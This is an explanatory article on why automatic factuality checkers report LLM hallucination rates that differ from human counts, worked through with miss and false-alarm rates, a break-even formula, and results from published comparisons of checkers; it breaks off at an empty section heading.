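# Quantification bias in automatic factuality checkers: why their hallucination rates differ from human counts, and how the counts are corrected

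## What a factuality checker does and what its error count means

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text that is often partly wrong. They misstate dates, or add details to a summary that are not in the original article. Researchers call these errors hallucinations, and usually report the percentage of a model's statements that are false or unsupported as its hallucination rate. People can measure this rate by looking up every statement, but this is slow and expensive. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check one short biography, and put the cost of checking 6,500 at $26,000. Researchers and companies therefore often use a second program, called a factuality checker, to read the statements and flag those it classifies as unsupported.

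The checker makes mistakes too. Unless they cancel out, the percentage it reports will differ from the one human annotators find in the same text. This gap is the checker's quantification bias, and it is sometimes tens of percentage points.

### From an answer to a percentage

*MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) gives an example from a conversation about air travel. A speaker named Lin says some airlines will blame labour problems and the weather as things outside their control. The other speaker, Trippler, accepts the weather as an excuse but not the labour problems. A language model (the generator) then summarises this in one sentence: some airlines say both things are beyond their control, and experts disagree.

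A factuality checker first splits the text into claims, which it then checks. A claim can be a whole sentence or an "atomic fact", a short statement containing one piece of information. For example, a sentence reporting that airlines say they cannot control the weather or labour problems, and that experts dispute both points, contains four atomic facts: the airlines' statement about weather, their statement about labour, and the experts' disagreement with each.

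Next the checker needs evidence. Here it uses the transcript, which is supplied with the task, as the source document is whenever a model writes a summary. When a model answers from memory, no document is supplied, so the checker has to find one. Min and colleagues used Wikipedia, while other checkers search the web.

The checker then labels each of the four claims, and three pass. The other, that experts dispute the point about weather, fails because Trippler conceded that point.

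The last step is to divide the number of flagged claims by the total number of claims. Here one claim out of four is flagged, so the error rate is 25%. Tang and colleagues treat the whole sentence as one claim and count it as supported only if everything in it is. Under that rule, the same sentence has an error rate of one out of one, or 100%.

The biographies that Min and colleagues studied averaged between 26 and 41 atomic facts each, depending on which model wrote them. In OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the checker is another OpenAI model, o3. It lists the factual claims in a response, and further copies take them in batches of ten, look them up with a browsing tool and mark each one true, false or unsure. Whoever reports the result has to decide how to treat the unsure claims.

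Min and colleagues report the share of facts that are supported, so the error rate is the remainder. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, which leaves 41.7%. That remainder includes facts that annotators gave a third label, "irrelevant", because they had nothing to do with the prompt. By the paper's label counts, about 32 points are facts that Wikipedia did not support and about 10 are irrelevant facts. The score also excludes every prompt that ChatGPT declined to answer.

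Some reports give a response-level error rate, the share of responses with at least one erroneous claim, instead of a claim-level rate. The two rates can change quite differently. OpenAI found that gpt-5-main's claim-level rate was 26% lower than that of the older GPT-4o, but that gpt-5-main gave 44% fewer responses with a major error.

### Supported is not the same as true

A checker compares a claim with evidence, and the evidence can be wrong. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, illustrate this with a news text that gives the title of Taylor Swift's album "1989" as "1988". A summary that repeats "1988" is false but faithful to the article, so a checker that sees only the article should pass it. The same checker should flag a summary that silently corrects the title as unfaithful, even though the correction is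 true.

Many researchers deliberately measure agreement with a given source rather than truth. *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) asks only whether a text agrees with its grounding document, regardless of outside facts, on the ground that truth about the world depends on what the judge knows and believes. Similarly, Min and colleagues let the user pick a knowledge source to trust and measure support by that source. A checker with web access gets closer to truth in the ordinary sense, though it still depends on the pages it finds.

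"Unsupported" also covers both claims that the evidence contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. Tang and colleagues put both under one label, as do Honovich and colleagues. A high unsupported rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean a high rate of false claims.

### Judges and trained checkers

Checkers come in two main types. The first, called an LLM judge, is a general-purpose language model prompted with the document and the claim and asked for a verdict. It needs no special training, and in the simplest setup it returns only a label.

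The second type is a smaller model trained for this one task. The MiniCheck models are the standard example. To make training data, Tang and colleagues had GPT-4 write documents in which each fact of a claim followed only from two sentences read together. They then had it rewrite the document without one of those sentences, so that the claim was no longer supported. About 14,000 synthetic examples of this and a related kind, plus 21,000 from an existing dataset, were enough to train a model with 770 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

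A trained checker of this type returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, which the user converts to a label by applying a threshold. Tang and colleagues count a claim as supported if it scores above 0.5 and as unsupported otherwise. The share of claims labeled unsupported this way may not match the share that people would reject.

The original argument for small trained checkers was that they cost less to run. On a test set of about 13,000 claims, the best MiniCheck model came within a point of GPT-4's average accuracy and cost $0.24 to run, against $107 for GPT-4. Those are 2024 models and prices, but neither trained checkers nor LLM judges have replaced the other. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) compared current detectors on answers written from retrieved documents. A basic LLM judge was competitive with the specialised methods,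 and all of them had ample room for improvement.

### Counting the checker's own mistakes

Measuring how far a checker's percentage is off requires human labels for the same claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) compared several checkers with human labels on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets. One of the datasets, FactCheck-GPT, pairs claims by ChatGPT with documents retrieved to check them. The table shows GPT-4 Turbo's results as a checker on FactCheck-GPT, with the paper's percentages rescaled to 1,000 claims.

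| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People say unsupported | 707 | 120 | 827 |
| People say supported | 44 | 129 | 173 |
| Total | 751 | 249 | 1,000 |

All the basic quantities come from these cells.

- The true error rate, **e**, is the share of claims that people call unsupported: 827 of 1,000, or 82.7%. "True" here means "according to the human labels", which have faults of their own.
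- The predicted error rate, **r**, is the share that the checker flags: 75.1%.
- Quantification bias is r minus e, about −7.5 percentage points. A negative bias means that the checker counts too few errors, a positive one that it counts too many.
- The miss rate, **M**, is the share of unsupported claims that the checker lets through: 120 of 827, or 14.5%.
- The false-alarm rate, **F**, is the share of supported claims that it flags: 44 of 173, or roughly 25%.

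Two summary scores combine M and F. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of claims the checker gets right in each row, here 80%. Researchers prefer it to plain accuracy, which is easy to inflate. If 90% of claims are supported, a checker that marks every claim as supported has 90% accuracy but only 50% balanced accuracy. Youden's J, which is 1 − M − F, rescales balanced accuracy so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. GPT-4 Turbo's J in the table is 0.6.

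Someone who runs a checker on new text sees only the bottom row. To fill in the other two rows, people have to label some claims that the checker has also labelled. These claims form a calibration set, and most corrections for the bias start from one.

Papers differ in what they call a false positive. Many authors, including Godbole and Jia, treat "supported" as the positive class, so a false positive is an unsupported claim that the checker passes. Their "false positive rate" is therefore M, and their "false negative rate" is F. Honovich and colleagues treat inconsistent texts as the positive class, so their false positives are false alarms. A reader who swapped the two rates in the example above would expect GPT-4 Turbo to flag 64% of the claims, but it flags 75%.

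### Labelling well and counting well

A checker can be used for classification, which means labeling each claim correctly, or for quantification, which means correctly estimating the overall share of claims with each label. A checker that is good at classification isn't necessarily good at quantification.

Suppose checker A makes 100 mistakes on 1,000 claims, 50 misses and 50 false alarms, and checker B makes 40 mistakes, all false alarms. B is the better classifier, but its estimate of the hallucination rate is four percentage points too high. A's estimate is exactly right because its misses and false alarms cancel out.

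A developer who chooses a checker by balanced accuracy can end up with the less accurate error count, as happens on FactCheck-GPT. GPT-4 Turbo has a balanced accuracy of 80% there, slightly above the 77.7% of Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, a newer trained checker from the MiniCheck series. But Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B flags 81.1% of the claims, which is only 1.6 points too low, while GPT-4 Turbo's count is about 7.5 points too low. The next section uses simple algebra to show how M, F and e combine to produce such a result.

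Most published tests of checkers measure only classification. The review *Hallucination to Truth* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2025) found that accuracy, precision, recall and the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) are widely used, and warned that such measures can mislead when one label is much more common than the other. Older studies often tested whether a checker's scores for whole systems correlated with human scores. Honovich and colleagues objected, reasonably, that such correlations reveal little about decisions on single texts, and switched to a measure that averages over all possible thresholds. Neither approach can detect a wrong count. A checker that doubled every system's error rate would still correlate perfectly with human scores, and a measure that fixes no threshold gives no count to compare with a human one.

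An agreement rate also doesn't determine a checker's bias. OpenAI reports that human reviewers agreed with one of its GPT-5 graders on 75% of claims. On that figure alone, the grader's error rate could be anywhere from 25 points below the human rate to 25 points above it, depending on which way the disagreements went.

### Who relies on the percentage

The share hardly matters for some uses. An editor who wants a list of suspicious sentences needs good labels but never adds them up. Three groups do depend on the share.

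Benchmark builders use a checker's error count to judge how much room for improvement remains on a task. If the checker counts too many errors, a task that the best systems have nearly solved will look unsolved. A hard task will look solved if the checker misses too many. Godbole and Jia therefore advise benchmark builders to measure the checker's bias on human-labelled claims before publishing scores.

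Developers use a checker's error count to compare one model with the next. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reduced factual error rates by roughly 60% on three sets of difficult prompts, as graded by a language model with web access. OpenAI adds that the rates do not reflect ordinary use, since it picked prompts on which models tend to fail. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives a similar warning about a response-level error rate measured on conversations that users had flagged for errors. This limitation is separate from quantification bias, because even a perfect checker would give a rate that holds only for the selected prompts.

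The third group reads leaderboards. Vectara has published hallucination rates for language models since 2023, and its original leaderboard takes them from a trained checker called HHEM (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). Vectara has since moved to a larger and harder set of documents, aiming to rank the strongest current models more accurately. A reader who only wants to know which model comes first can use a biased checker, provided that the bias is about the same for every model on the list. Godbole and Jia argue that no one should assume this, and that researchers should check the checker by hand on claims from both systems before saying that one hallucinates less than the other.

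## How two kinds of mistake push the count up or down

How far a checker's count is off depends on its miss rate M, its false-alarm rate F, and the true error rate e of the text. The true error rate matters because it determines how many errors the checker could miss and how many correct claims it could wrongly flag.

Suppose a checker misses 30% of erroneous claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. One generator produces 1,000 claims, of which 600 are wrong. The checker catches 420 of those and wrongly flags 40 of the 400 supported ones, so it reports an error rate of 46% when the true rate is 60%. A much better generator produces 1,000 claims with only 50 errors. The checker catches 35 of those and adds 95 false alarms, so it reports 13% when the true rate is 5%. The same checker's count is 14 points too low for the first generator and 8 points too high for the second.

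### The formula

A flagged claim is either an error that the checker caught or a supported claim that it flagged by mistake. Caught errors make up e(1 − M) of all claims, and false alarms make up (1 − e)F. The predicted error rate is therefore

r = e(1 − M) + (1 − e)F

and subtracting e gives the bias:

r − e = (1 − e)F − eM

The caught errors drop out. What remains is the false alarms minus the misses, each as a share of all claims. These are equal when e = F/(F + M), which is the break-even error rate. With it, the bias can also take this form:

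r − e = (F + M) × (break-even rate − e)

The checker counts too many errors when the true rate is below break-even and too few when it is above, and the bias grows in proportion to the distance from break-even. The checker in the example breaks even at 0.10/0.40, or 25%. A true rate of 60% is 35 points higher, so the checker's count is 35 × 0.40 = 14 points too low.

The break-even rate depends only on the ratio of F to M. A far better checker, with M = 3% and F = 1%, also breaks even at 25%. But its F + M is a tenth as large, so at a true rate of 60% its count would be only 1.4 points too low.

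The same bias occurs in classifiers that aren't language models. *Counting Positives Accurately Despite Inaccurate Classification* (Forman, 2005) addresses the problem of estimating totals, such as the number of news articles about terrorism each month. The obvious method, which Forman called "classify and count", is to train a classifier, run it on every article and count the positives. Forman tested this on 21 text-classification tasks, varying the share of positives in the test set from 5% to 95%. The totals were consistently biased, and extra training data didn't fix this because each classifier remained tuned to one percentage of positives.

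González, Castaño and colleagues (2016), in *A Review on Quantification Learning*, state the result as a theorem and credit it to a later paper by Forman. They illustrate it with seven hypothetical classifiers, all 90% accurate. One misses 24% of positives (M = 24%) and wrongly counts 4% of negatives as positive (F = 4%), so if every item were positive, it would count only 76% of them. Another misses no positives but has F = 14%, so it would report 14% positives in a set with none.

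*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the same algebra to LLM judges, with "correct" as the positive class. Its example judge accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones, the same rates as in the example above. This judge overstates a model's accuracy whenever the true accuracy is below 75%. The break-even point is the same as before, since 75% accuracy is a 25% error rate.

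The theorem assumes that M and F stay the same when e changes. González and colleagues explain that this holds if each class keeps the same kind of items and only the proportions of the two classes shift. Real generators meet this condition only roughly, because the checker's error rates also vary with the text.

The formula explains why GPT-4 Turbo labels the claims in FactCheck-GPT slightly better than Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B but estimates the share of unsupported claims less accurately. By the error rates that Godbole and Jia report, GPT-4 Turbo's two kinds of mistake would cancel out if 64% of the claims were unsupported, and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's would if 79% were. The true share is 82.7%. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B wrongly flags more than a third of the supported claims, but the set has so few of them that these false flags roughly offset the unsupported claims it misses.

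### Three checkers on the same summaries

The disagreement is larger on *TofuEval* (2024), a benchmark of single-topic dialogue summaries where errors are less common. Six language models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and small open models such as Vicuna-7B, wrote the summaries in its MediaSum part. Human annotators rejected 18.6% to 20.4% of each model's sentences, or about 19.5% on average.

The table shows the formula's results for three of the checkers that Godbole and Jia tested on these sentences. MiniCheck-RoBERTa is another trained checker from the MiniCheck series.

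| Checker | M | F | Balanced accuracy | Break-even rate | Predicted error rate (r) | Bias in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 59.3% | 3.7% | 68.5% | 6% | 11% | −9 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 47.5% | 8.4% | 72.1% | 15% | 17% | −3 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 37.3% | 25.1% | 68.8% | 40% | 32% | +13 |

GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa have almost the same balanced accuracy, but their hallucination counts differ by a factor of three. People rejected about one sentence in five, while GPT-4 Turbo rejected one in nine and MiniCheck-RoBERTa rejected one in three.

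The difference comes from each checker's balance of false alarms and misses. GPT-4 Turbo rarely flags a supported sentence but misses most of the unsupported ones, so it undercounts unless errors are very rare. MiniCheck-RoBERTa flags a quarter of the supported sentences, and supported sentences outnumber unsupported ones by four to one, so it overcounts. With these rates, GPT-4 Turbo would undercount and MiniCheck-RoBERTa would overcount for any generator with a true error rate between 6% and 40%.

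The calculated rates match those the checkers produced. Averaged over the six generators, GPT-4 Turbo flagged 11.2% of sentences, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B 17.1% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa 32.3%. Because Godbole and Jia measured M and F on the same sentences, the match confirms only the arithmetic and doesn't show that the formula would predict the count on new summaries.

### A right total from wrong labels

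Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B has the most accurate count in the table, at 2.5 points too low, but it misses almost half of the errors, and 40% of its flags are wrong. Per 1,000 sentences with 195 errors, it catches 102 errors, misses 93 and flags 68 supported sentences by mistake. The count is nearly right because the 68 false alarms offset most of the 93 misses.

If 15% of the sentences were wrong instead of 19.5%, the same checker would miss 71 errors and raise 71 false alarms, so its count would be exact.

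A checker with no ability to detect errors can still get the total right. On MediaSum, one that flags 19.5% of sentences at random would report the correct error rate, with a balanced accuracy of 50% and a J of zero. Forman pointed out in 2005 that a mediocre classifier can count well if its two kinds of mistake balance.

This balance holds only near one error rate. Suppose a team checks Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B against human labels on MediaSum, finds the count close enough, and then uses the checker on other generators. With the same M and F, it would report 10.6% for a generator whose true rate is 5%, and 26% for one whose true rate is 40%. Forman called it "ill-conceived" to try to balance the two kinds of mistake when training a classifier, because the right balance depends on the share of positives in future text, which is not known in advance.

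A single matching total is therefore weak evidence that a checker counts well. Matching totals across several generators with very different error rates would be stronger evidence, because with M and F fixed, the two kinds of mistake can cancel at only one error rate. The six MediaSum generators can't provide this test because their true error rates are within two points of each other.

### Why differences between generators shrink

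Collecting the terms in e turns the formula for r into a straight line:

r = F + (1 − M − F)e = F + J × e

If the checker has the same M and F for two generators, F cancels when one reported rate is subtracted from the other, so the reported gap is J times the true gap. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this for LLM judges in general. On MediaSum, GPT-4 Turbo's J is 0.37, so a true difference of 10 points between two generators would be reported as 3.7 points.

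As long as J is positive, the better generator still has the lower expected measured rate, but a smaller gap is harder to tell from noise. Suppose two generators have error rates of 20% and 15%. With human labels, this gap would just reach statistical significance at the usual 5% level with about 440 claims from each generator. With GPT-4 Turbo's labels, the rates would be about 11.1% and 9.3%, and it would take about 2,050 claims from each to reach the same level, assuming the claims are independent. That may be affordable, since a checker's labels cost little.

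Percentage improvements are a bigger problem because checking more claims doesn't correct them. If a new model halves the true error rate from 20% to 10%, the rate measured by GPT-4 Turbo would drop from 11.1% to 7.4%, a reduction of a third. The rate measured by MiniCheck-RoBERTa would drop from 32.6% to 28.9%, a reduction of about 12%. The measured reduction is smaller than the true one whenever F is above zero and M and F are the same for both models being compared.

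OpenAI reported a reduction of roughly 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the grader's miss rate (M) and false-alarm rate (F) were the same for the old and new models, the true reduction was larger than reported. But if the new model's remaining errors were harder to spot, M was higher for that model, and the true reduction could have been smaller.

Collot and colleagues, mostly at Meta, recommend choosing judges by balanced accuracy, because a high J preserves more of the difference between models. In 100,000 simulated choices among three judges with random error rates, the judge with the highest balanced accuracy ranked models best 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the judge with the highest plain accuracy.

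The advice to choose the judge with the higher J is for comparing models, and in one of the paper's own examples, following it means choosing the worse judge for counting. Two judges label the same 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violate a policy. The judge with the higher J (0.61 against 0.49) flags 19.6% of the responses, while the other flags 11.6%, which is closer to the true 8.3%.

### The floor set by false alarms

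Because r = F + J × e, a generator that never makes a mistake still gets a reported error rate of F, and improving the generator cannot bring the rate below that.

If a checker with M = 20% and F = 5% evaluates 10,000 claims from a generator with a true error rate of 1%, it catches 80 of the 100 errors and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 supported claims. The reported error rate is 5.75%, almost six times the true rate, and about six out of seven flags are false alarms. If the generator had improved from a true error rate of 5% to 1%, its reported rate would have fallen only from 8.75% to 5.75%, a reduction of about a third when the true reduction was four-fifths.

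When errors are this rare, a checker's false-alarm rate matters far more than its miss rate. Catching every error would raise the reported rate only slightly, to 5.95%, while halving the false-alarm rate F would lower it to about 3.3%. The direction of the bias can also change over the life of a benchmark as generators improve. With its miss and false-alarm rates from MediaSum, GPT-4 Turbo counts too few errors when a generator's true error rate is above 6% and too many when it is below.

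F is still far from negligible in current checkers. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports on a fact-checking engine that accepts 81.9% of supported claims and flags 77.2% of unsupported ones, averaged over the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact, so F is about 18% and M about 23%. If those averages held for some new text, the engine would report an error rate of 18% for a generator that made no errors and 21% for one with a true rate of 5%. The reported rate would equal the true rate at 44%.

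A stricter checker can reject more supported claims, which raises the number of errors it reports even for error-free text. One of the engine's rules compares the numbers in a claim with those in the evidence. On the test claims, this rule rejected 107 supported claims and 29 unsupported ones. All 136 rejections raise the error count, but only 29 correspond to real errors. *GauntletScore* warns that such counts don't show the rule's net effect on balanced accuracy, because unsupported claims are rarer and each one therefore carries more weight in that score. A rule can thus improve balanced accuracy while making the total error count less accurate.

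The relevant F is the false-alarm rate on the generator's own claims, which can be lower than the checker's average. On news summaries in RAGTruth, another dataset that Godbole and Jia examined, MiniCheck-RoBERTa wrongly flagged 16.5% of supported claims across six generators. It flagged only 7.7% of all claims by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is below the minimum that the average F would imply, though still far above the 0.8% that people rejected.

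### From claims to whole responses

At the response level, a single false alarm is enough to fail a flawless response.

If a checker has a 5% chance of wrongly flagging each supported claim, independently of the others, a response with ten supported claims has a 60% chance (0.95 to the tenth power) of passing, so 40% of such responses get flagged. With 30 supported claims, about the length of the biographies in *FActScore*, 79% get flagged. To flag only 5% of flawless ten-claim responses, a checker would need about a 0.5% chance of wrongly flagging each claim.

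Now suppose one of the ten claims is wrong and the checker misses 20% of errors. The response passes only if the checker misses that claim and raises no false alarm on the other nine, which happens 13% of the time. The miss rate is therefore lower for these responses than for single claims, partly because a false alarm on a correct claim can flag a bad response for the wrong reason. Both effects get stronger as responses get longer, and they push the response-level count up.

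On MediaSum's short summaries, the response-level count can be far too low or far too high. For one of the six generators, people found at least one unsupported sentence in 49.0% of summaries. GPT-4 Turbo's figure was 19.2% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's was 78.8%, both off by almost 30 points. On single sentences from the same generator, their biases were only −12.9 and +12.2 points. The whole-summary errors were smaller for the other five generators, where GPT-4 Turbo's figure was 12.5 to 15.2 points too low and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's was 19 to 25 points too high.

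The 40% figure relies on the mistakes being independent, and they may not be. A checker that misreads a document could wrongly flag several claims in the same response. If false alarms always affected all ten claims in a response together, only 5% of flawless ten-claim responses would be flagged, compared with 50% if no response had more than one false alarm.

Real errors bunch together too. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) looked at 40 answers that three AI tools gave to questions about a set of documents. Four of Gemini's ten answers contained hallucinations, with an average of four in each. If those sixteen hallucinations had been scattered at random over the ten answers, they would have affected about eight, twice as many, though the sample is tiny.

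When errors are bunched in a few responses, the response-level count can be wrong even if the claim-level count is exactly right. Suppose there are 100 responses of ten claims each, with every claim wrong in 20 responses and every claim correct in the other 80. A checker that misses 20% of wrong claims (M) and flags 5% of correct ones (F) gives the correct claim-level rate of 20%, because its misses and false alarms cancel out. It flags practically all of the 20 bad responses and, if its false alarms are independent, about 32 of the 80 good ones. It therefore reports that 52% of responses contain an error, when the true figure is 20%.

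The MediaSum figures suggest a milder version of this. For the extreme generator, people found errors in 19.2% of sentences and 49.0% of summaries. If errors fell on sentences independently, those rates would imply summaries of about three sentences. MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 31.4% of sentences and 78.8% of summaries, which would imply about four sentences on the same assumption. Both sets of rates come from the same summaries, so the checker's flags must be spread more evenly across them than the errors that people found.

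## How far checkers' counts differ from human counts

Godbole and Jia compared checkers with people on fourteen datasets, including FactCheck-GPT and MediaSum. The gaps across the full set are often much larger than on those two. The checkers' counts ranged from 18 points below the human count to 64 points above it.

### Five checkers on fourteen datasets

The claims come from the validation part of LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 datasets in which human annotators had marked each claim as supported or unsupported by a document. Godbole and Jia split one of them, RAGTruth, into its four parts because the tasks differ, which brought the total to 14 datasets. Two of the parts contain news summaries, one (MARCO) answers to search questions, and one (Yelp) descriptions of businesses written from structured data.

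Two of the five checkers were prompted OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The other three were trained checkers from the MiniCheck series: Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, MiniCheck-RoBERTa and MiniCheck-FT5, which has 770 million parameters.

For each generator, Godbole and Jia compared the share of claims that people had marked as unsupported with the share that each checker flagged. Twelve of the datasets contain text from two to six generators each, which gives 61 combinations of generator and dataset. The paper's text defines bias as the human rate minus the checker's rate, but its tables, and the figures below, use the checker's rate minus the human rate.

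The table shows the percentage of claims that people and each checker rejected in five of the datasets.

| Dataset and source of the text | People | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck-FT5 | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal, GPT-3 | 76.2 | 63.0 | 68.6 | 65.6 | 68.3 | 72.5 |
| WiCE, human authors | 67.0 | 54.7 | 58.7 | 63.0 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| ExpertQA, GPT-4 with evidence added afterwards | 22.1 | 52.8 | 54.1 | 74.8 | 73.8 | 86.3 |
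| RAGTruth-MARCO, Llama-2-70B | 3.6 | 21.0 | 28.1 | 26.2 | 27.8 | 32.3 |
| RAGTruth-Yelp, GPT-4 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 23.6 | 9.9 | 57.7 | 31.9 |

In Reveal, a set of model-written answers to questions, people judged 67% to 79% of the claims unsupported, depending on which model wrote them, and GPT-4 Turbo's counts were 8 to 13 points too low. On WiCE, a set of sentences from Wikipedia, GPT-4 Turbo's count was 12 points too low and MiniCheck-RoBERTa's was 13 points too high. On Yelp, people judged almost none of GPT-4's claims unsupported, but MiniCheck-FT5 flagged more than half of them.

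GPT-4 Turbo's count was off by an average of 7.1 points across the 61 combinations, ignoring the sign. The average was 8.5 points for Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, 10.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 12.8 for MiniCheck-FT5 and 16.7 for MiniCheck-RoBERTa. The last three have nearly the same average balanced accuracy, from 72.2% to 73.3%, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa has the highest of the three even though its counts are the furthest off. ExpertQA, a set of long answers to specialists' questions, raises every checker's average error. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo was off by 5.7 points and MiniCheck-RoBERTa by 13.6.

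MiniCheck-RoBERTa errs in a predictable direction, counting too many errors in 56 of the 61 combinations. GPT-4 Turbo counted too many in 33 and too few in 28, so a reader can't tell without more information whether to adjust an error rate it produces up or down.

On ExpertQA and MARCO, all five checkers rejected far more of most generators' output than people did. A gap of 20 or 30 points shared by five different checkers may be partly due to the human labels. Godbole and Jia assume the labels are accurate, but they acknowledge that annotators and checkers do not always have the same information.

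### How much the break-even rate explains

The break-even rate explains the direction of most of these gaps, because a checker undercounts errors when the true error rate is above its break-even rate and overcounts them when it is below. On Reveal, GPT-4 Turbo misses 16.1% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 7.5% of supported ones, so it breaks even at a true error rate of 32%. Reveal's true rates are more than twice that, so GPT-4 Turbo undercounts. On MARCO it breaks even at 38%, but people rejected less than 9% of each generator's claims, so it overcounts for all six generators. WiCE's true error rate of 67% is above GPT-4 Turbo's break-even rate of 37% and below MiniCheck-RoBERTa's 86%, so GPT-4 Turbo undercounts and MiniCheck-RoBERTa overcounts on the same sentences.

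For a whole dataset, as on MediaSum, this only confirms the arithmetic. A harder test is to use a checker's M and F for the whole dataset to predict the direction of its bias for each generator. Five checkers and 61 combinations give 305 such predictions, and 265 of them are right.

The 87% success rate somewhat overstates how well the rule predicts the direction of bias. Each generator's claims helped determine the M and F used in the prediction, and some checkers overcount almost everywhere, which makes the direction easy to guess. GPT-4 Turbo is the best test because it overcounts in some cases and undercounts in others. The rule predicts its direction of bias correctly for 43 of the 61 combinations. In 17 of the 18 failures, the bias was only about five points or less.

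The remaining, more serious failure comes from ExpertQA, where GPT-4 wrote answers in several setups. People rejected 20.3% of its claims when it retrieved passages first and answered from them, and 22.1% when it answered first and a search supplied the evidence afterwards. Because the true rates are so close, the formula predicts that GPT-4 Turbo should flag about 36% of claims in both setups, but it flagged 9.8% in the first and 52.8% in the second.

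The false-alarm rate, F, must have differed between the two setups. It was at most 12% in the first, even if every flag was a false alarm, and at least 39% in the second, even if the checker caught every error. The formula still holds in each setup, but an average F for the dataset describes neither.

A checker with constant M and F shrinks the difference between two generators, as the previous section showed, but a checker whose F varies between generators can exaggerate it. On MARCO, people rejected 0.6% of GPT-4's claims and 3.6% of Llama-2-70B's, a difference of 3 points. GPT-4 Turbo, the checker, rejected 3.2% and 21.0%, a difference of almost 18 points. Its false-alarm rate was at most 3.2% on GPT-4's answers and at least 18% on Llama-2-70B's, although both models were doing the same task.

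The break-even rate is even less useful for text that no one has labelled. GPT-4 Turbo's ranges from 3% on one set of news summaries (AggreFact-CNN) to 64% on FactCheck-GPT. Its average M and F over all the datasets give a single break-even rate of 26%. Using that rate to predict whether the count is too high or too low gives the right answer for 38 of the 61 combinations, compared with 33 for always guessing "too high". The prediction also requires the true error rate, which a user wouldn't know in practice, so even this small advantage isn't available.

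A checker's bias on one dataset is a poor predictor of its bias on another. A later section covers the causes of the variation in M and F, such as word overlap between a claim and its document.

### Different checkers flag different claims

GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B had the highest balanced accuracy of the five checkers, less than two points apart, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia took all the claims that at least one of the two had flagged and measured what share both had flagged. This overlap was below 50% on 5 of the 14 datasets and below 65% on 9.

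If two checkers each flag 100 claims, an overlap of 50% means that they share about 67 and each flags about 33 that the other doesn't, even though their error counts are identical. The overlap was lowest on the nine datasets where less than a quarter of the claims are unsupported. Such low rates are probably more typical of current generators.

On ExpertQA, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B have similar balanced accuracies (60.8% and 60.0%), but GPT-4 Turbo misses 47% of the errors and wrongly flags 32% of the supported claims, while Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B misses 33% and wrongly flags 47%. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a model gets wrong may therefore reach different conclusions depending on the checker.

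Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, compared a more varied group of methods on dialogue and question answering: measures of word overlap and similarity of meaning, trained classifiers and a GPT-4 judge. They found even less agreement, with most methods correlating weakly with each other. GPT-4 agreed best with human labels on average.

In the same study, overlap between checkers' correct labels could be misleading. On two parts of a dialogue benchmark called Begin, a trained consistency evaluator and a similarity measure shared more than 80% of their correct labels, and both overlapped heavily with the more accurate methods. But these two labelled every response as a hallucination. The labels were usually right because most of the responses were hallucinations. They were useless as error counts, since a checker that flags everything gives a hallucination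 rate of 100% for any generator.

### Misjudging the room for improvement

Godbole and Jia measured what they call headroom, the room for improvement left on each dataset, as the lowest error rate of any generator tested. They then recalculated it from each checker's labels.

In the Yelp data, people judged 2.7% of the claims by GPT-3.5 Turbo, the best generator, to be unsupported. The lowest rate MiniCheck-FT5 gave any generator was 37.1%. The gap is larger for whole texts. People found at least one unsupported claim in 5.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's descriptions, while MiniCheck-FT5 flagged at least one in 59.7% of them.

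Checkers can also put the headroom too low. On AggreFact-XSum, a set of very short news summaries, people found error rates of 49% for the better of the two generators and 52% for the other. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B's lowest count was 36%, and it was for the generator that people had found slightly worse. On MediaSum, GPT-4 Turbo put the headroom 12 points too low, while MiniCheck-RoBERTa put it 11 points too high.

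Godbole and Jia suspect that checkers are also more biased against smaller models. On one set of RAGTruth's news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the headroom by 0.8 points for the two large OpenAI models and by 7.3 points for the two models with 7 billion parameters. However, the 7.3-point figure compares two different models, because Llama-2-7B had the lower error rate in the human counts (11.1%) and Mistral-7B had the lower rate in GPT-4 Turbo's (18.4%). GPT-4 Turbo overestimated the error rate by 9.0 points for Llama-2-7B but by 2.1 points for Mistral-7B, so size alone doesn't explain the larger overestimate for the small models.

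### When a checker orders two systems wrongly

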